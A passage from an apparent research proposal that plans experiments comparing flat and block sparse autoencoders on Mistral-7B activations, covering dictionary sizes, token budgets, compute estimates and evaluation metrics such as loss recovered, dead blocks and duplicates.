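| 524,288 | 524,288 | 262,144 | 131,072 | 65,536 | 3.0 billion |
| 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 262,144 | 7.5 billion |

Comparisons along a row vary the block size at a fixed number of columns, and comparisons down a column vary G at a fixed block size. The token counts follow the 0.65 power rule from flat SAEs. Nobody knows whether blocks follow the same rule, so the study should repeat the two middle rows with a quarter of the tokens and with four times as many. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the study should tune the learning rate separately for each block size on the small dictionaries and extrapolate to the larger ones. Running three seeds for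 every row except the largest would show how much of any difference is noise.

The encoder work for the whole grid would take about 21 days on one A100 at peak speed, nearly all of it for the bottom row. Actual training is much slower than peak, and the repeated runs add to the total, but a group with eight GPUs could finish it in weeks. Computing the activations takes only one pass through the first quarter of Mistral-7B if all the dictionaries train on the same stream.

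Each run should report:

- **Loss recovered.** The increase in next-token loss in absolute terms as well as the percentage score, since high percentages hide large differences. Each block size needs its own fit of error against width, to show whether the flat SAE's lead in reconstruction grows or shrinks.
- **Dead blocks.** The share that stay silent for 10 million tokens. With the active numbers fixed, the average unit in the widest dictionaries fires about 300 times in that window whatever the block size, so the same threshold is fair to all of them.
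- **Duplicates.** The overlap between 10,000 randomly chosen blocks and every other block. This takes about as much work as encoding 10,000 × b tokens, whereas comparing all pairs in a dictionary of a million blocks would take a hundred times as much.
- **Rank.** The distribution of effective rank across blocks, computed from their contributions. If most blocks stay near rank one at every width, the doubt about language is probably right.
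- **Units per feature.** The number of latents or blocks that respond to each of a few hundred known features, both common and rare, along with the number of rare features that have any unit at all.

The last measurement tests the manifold argument. If the number of flat latents per common feature keeps rising with width while the number of blocks stays at one or two, and the block dictionaries also find more rare features, then flat SAEs are wasting capacity and a much larger block run would be justified. If both numbers level off, the manifolds are not using up the flat SAE's capacity, and the case for blocks would depend on their absorption and member-prediction results. The runs at 524,288 columns would already show whether SASA's lead on those tests survives a tenfold increase in width. If dead or duplicate blocks increase down a column of the table, that would suggest a problem with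 the training method, and it would be worth trying a remedy such as Tournament Top-K before giving up on blocks.
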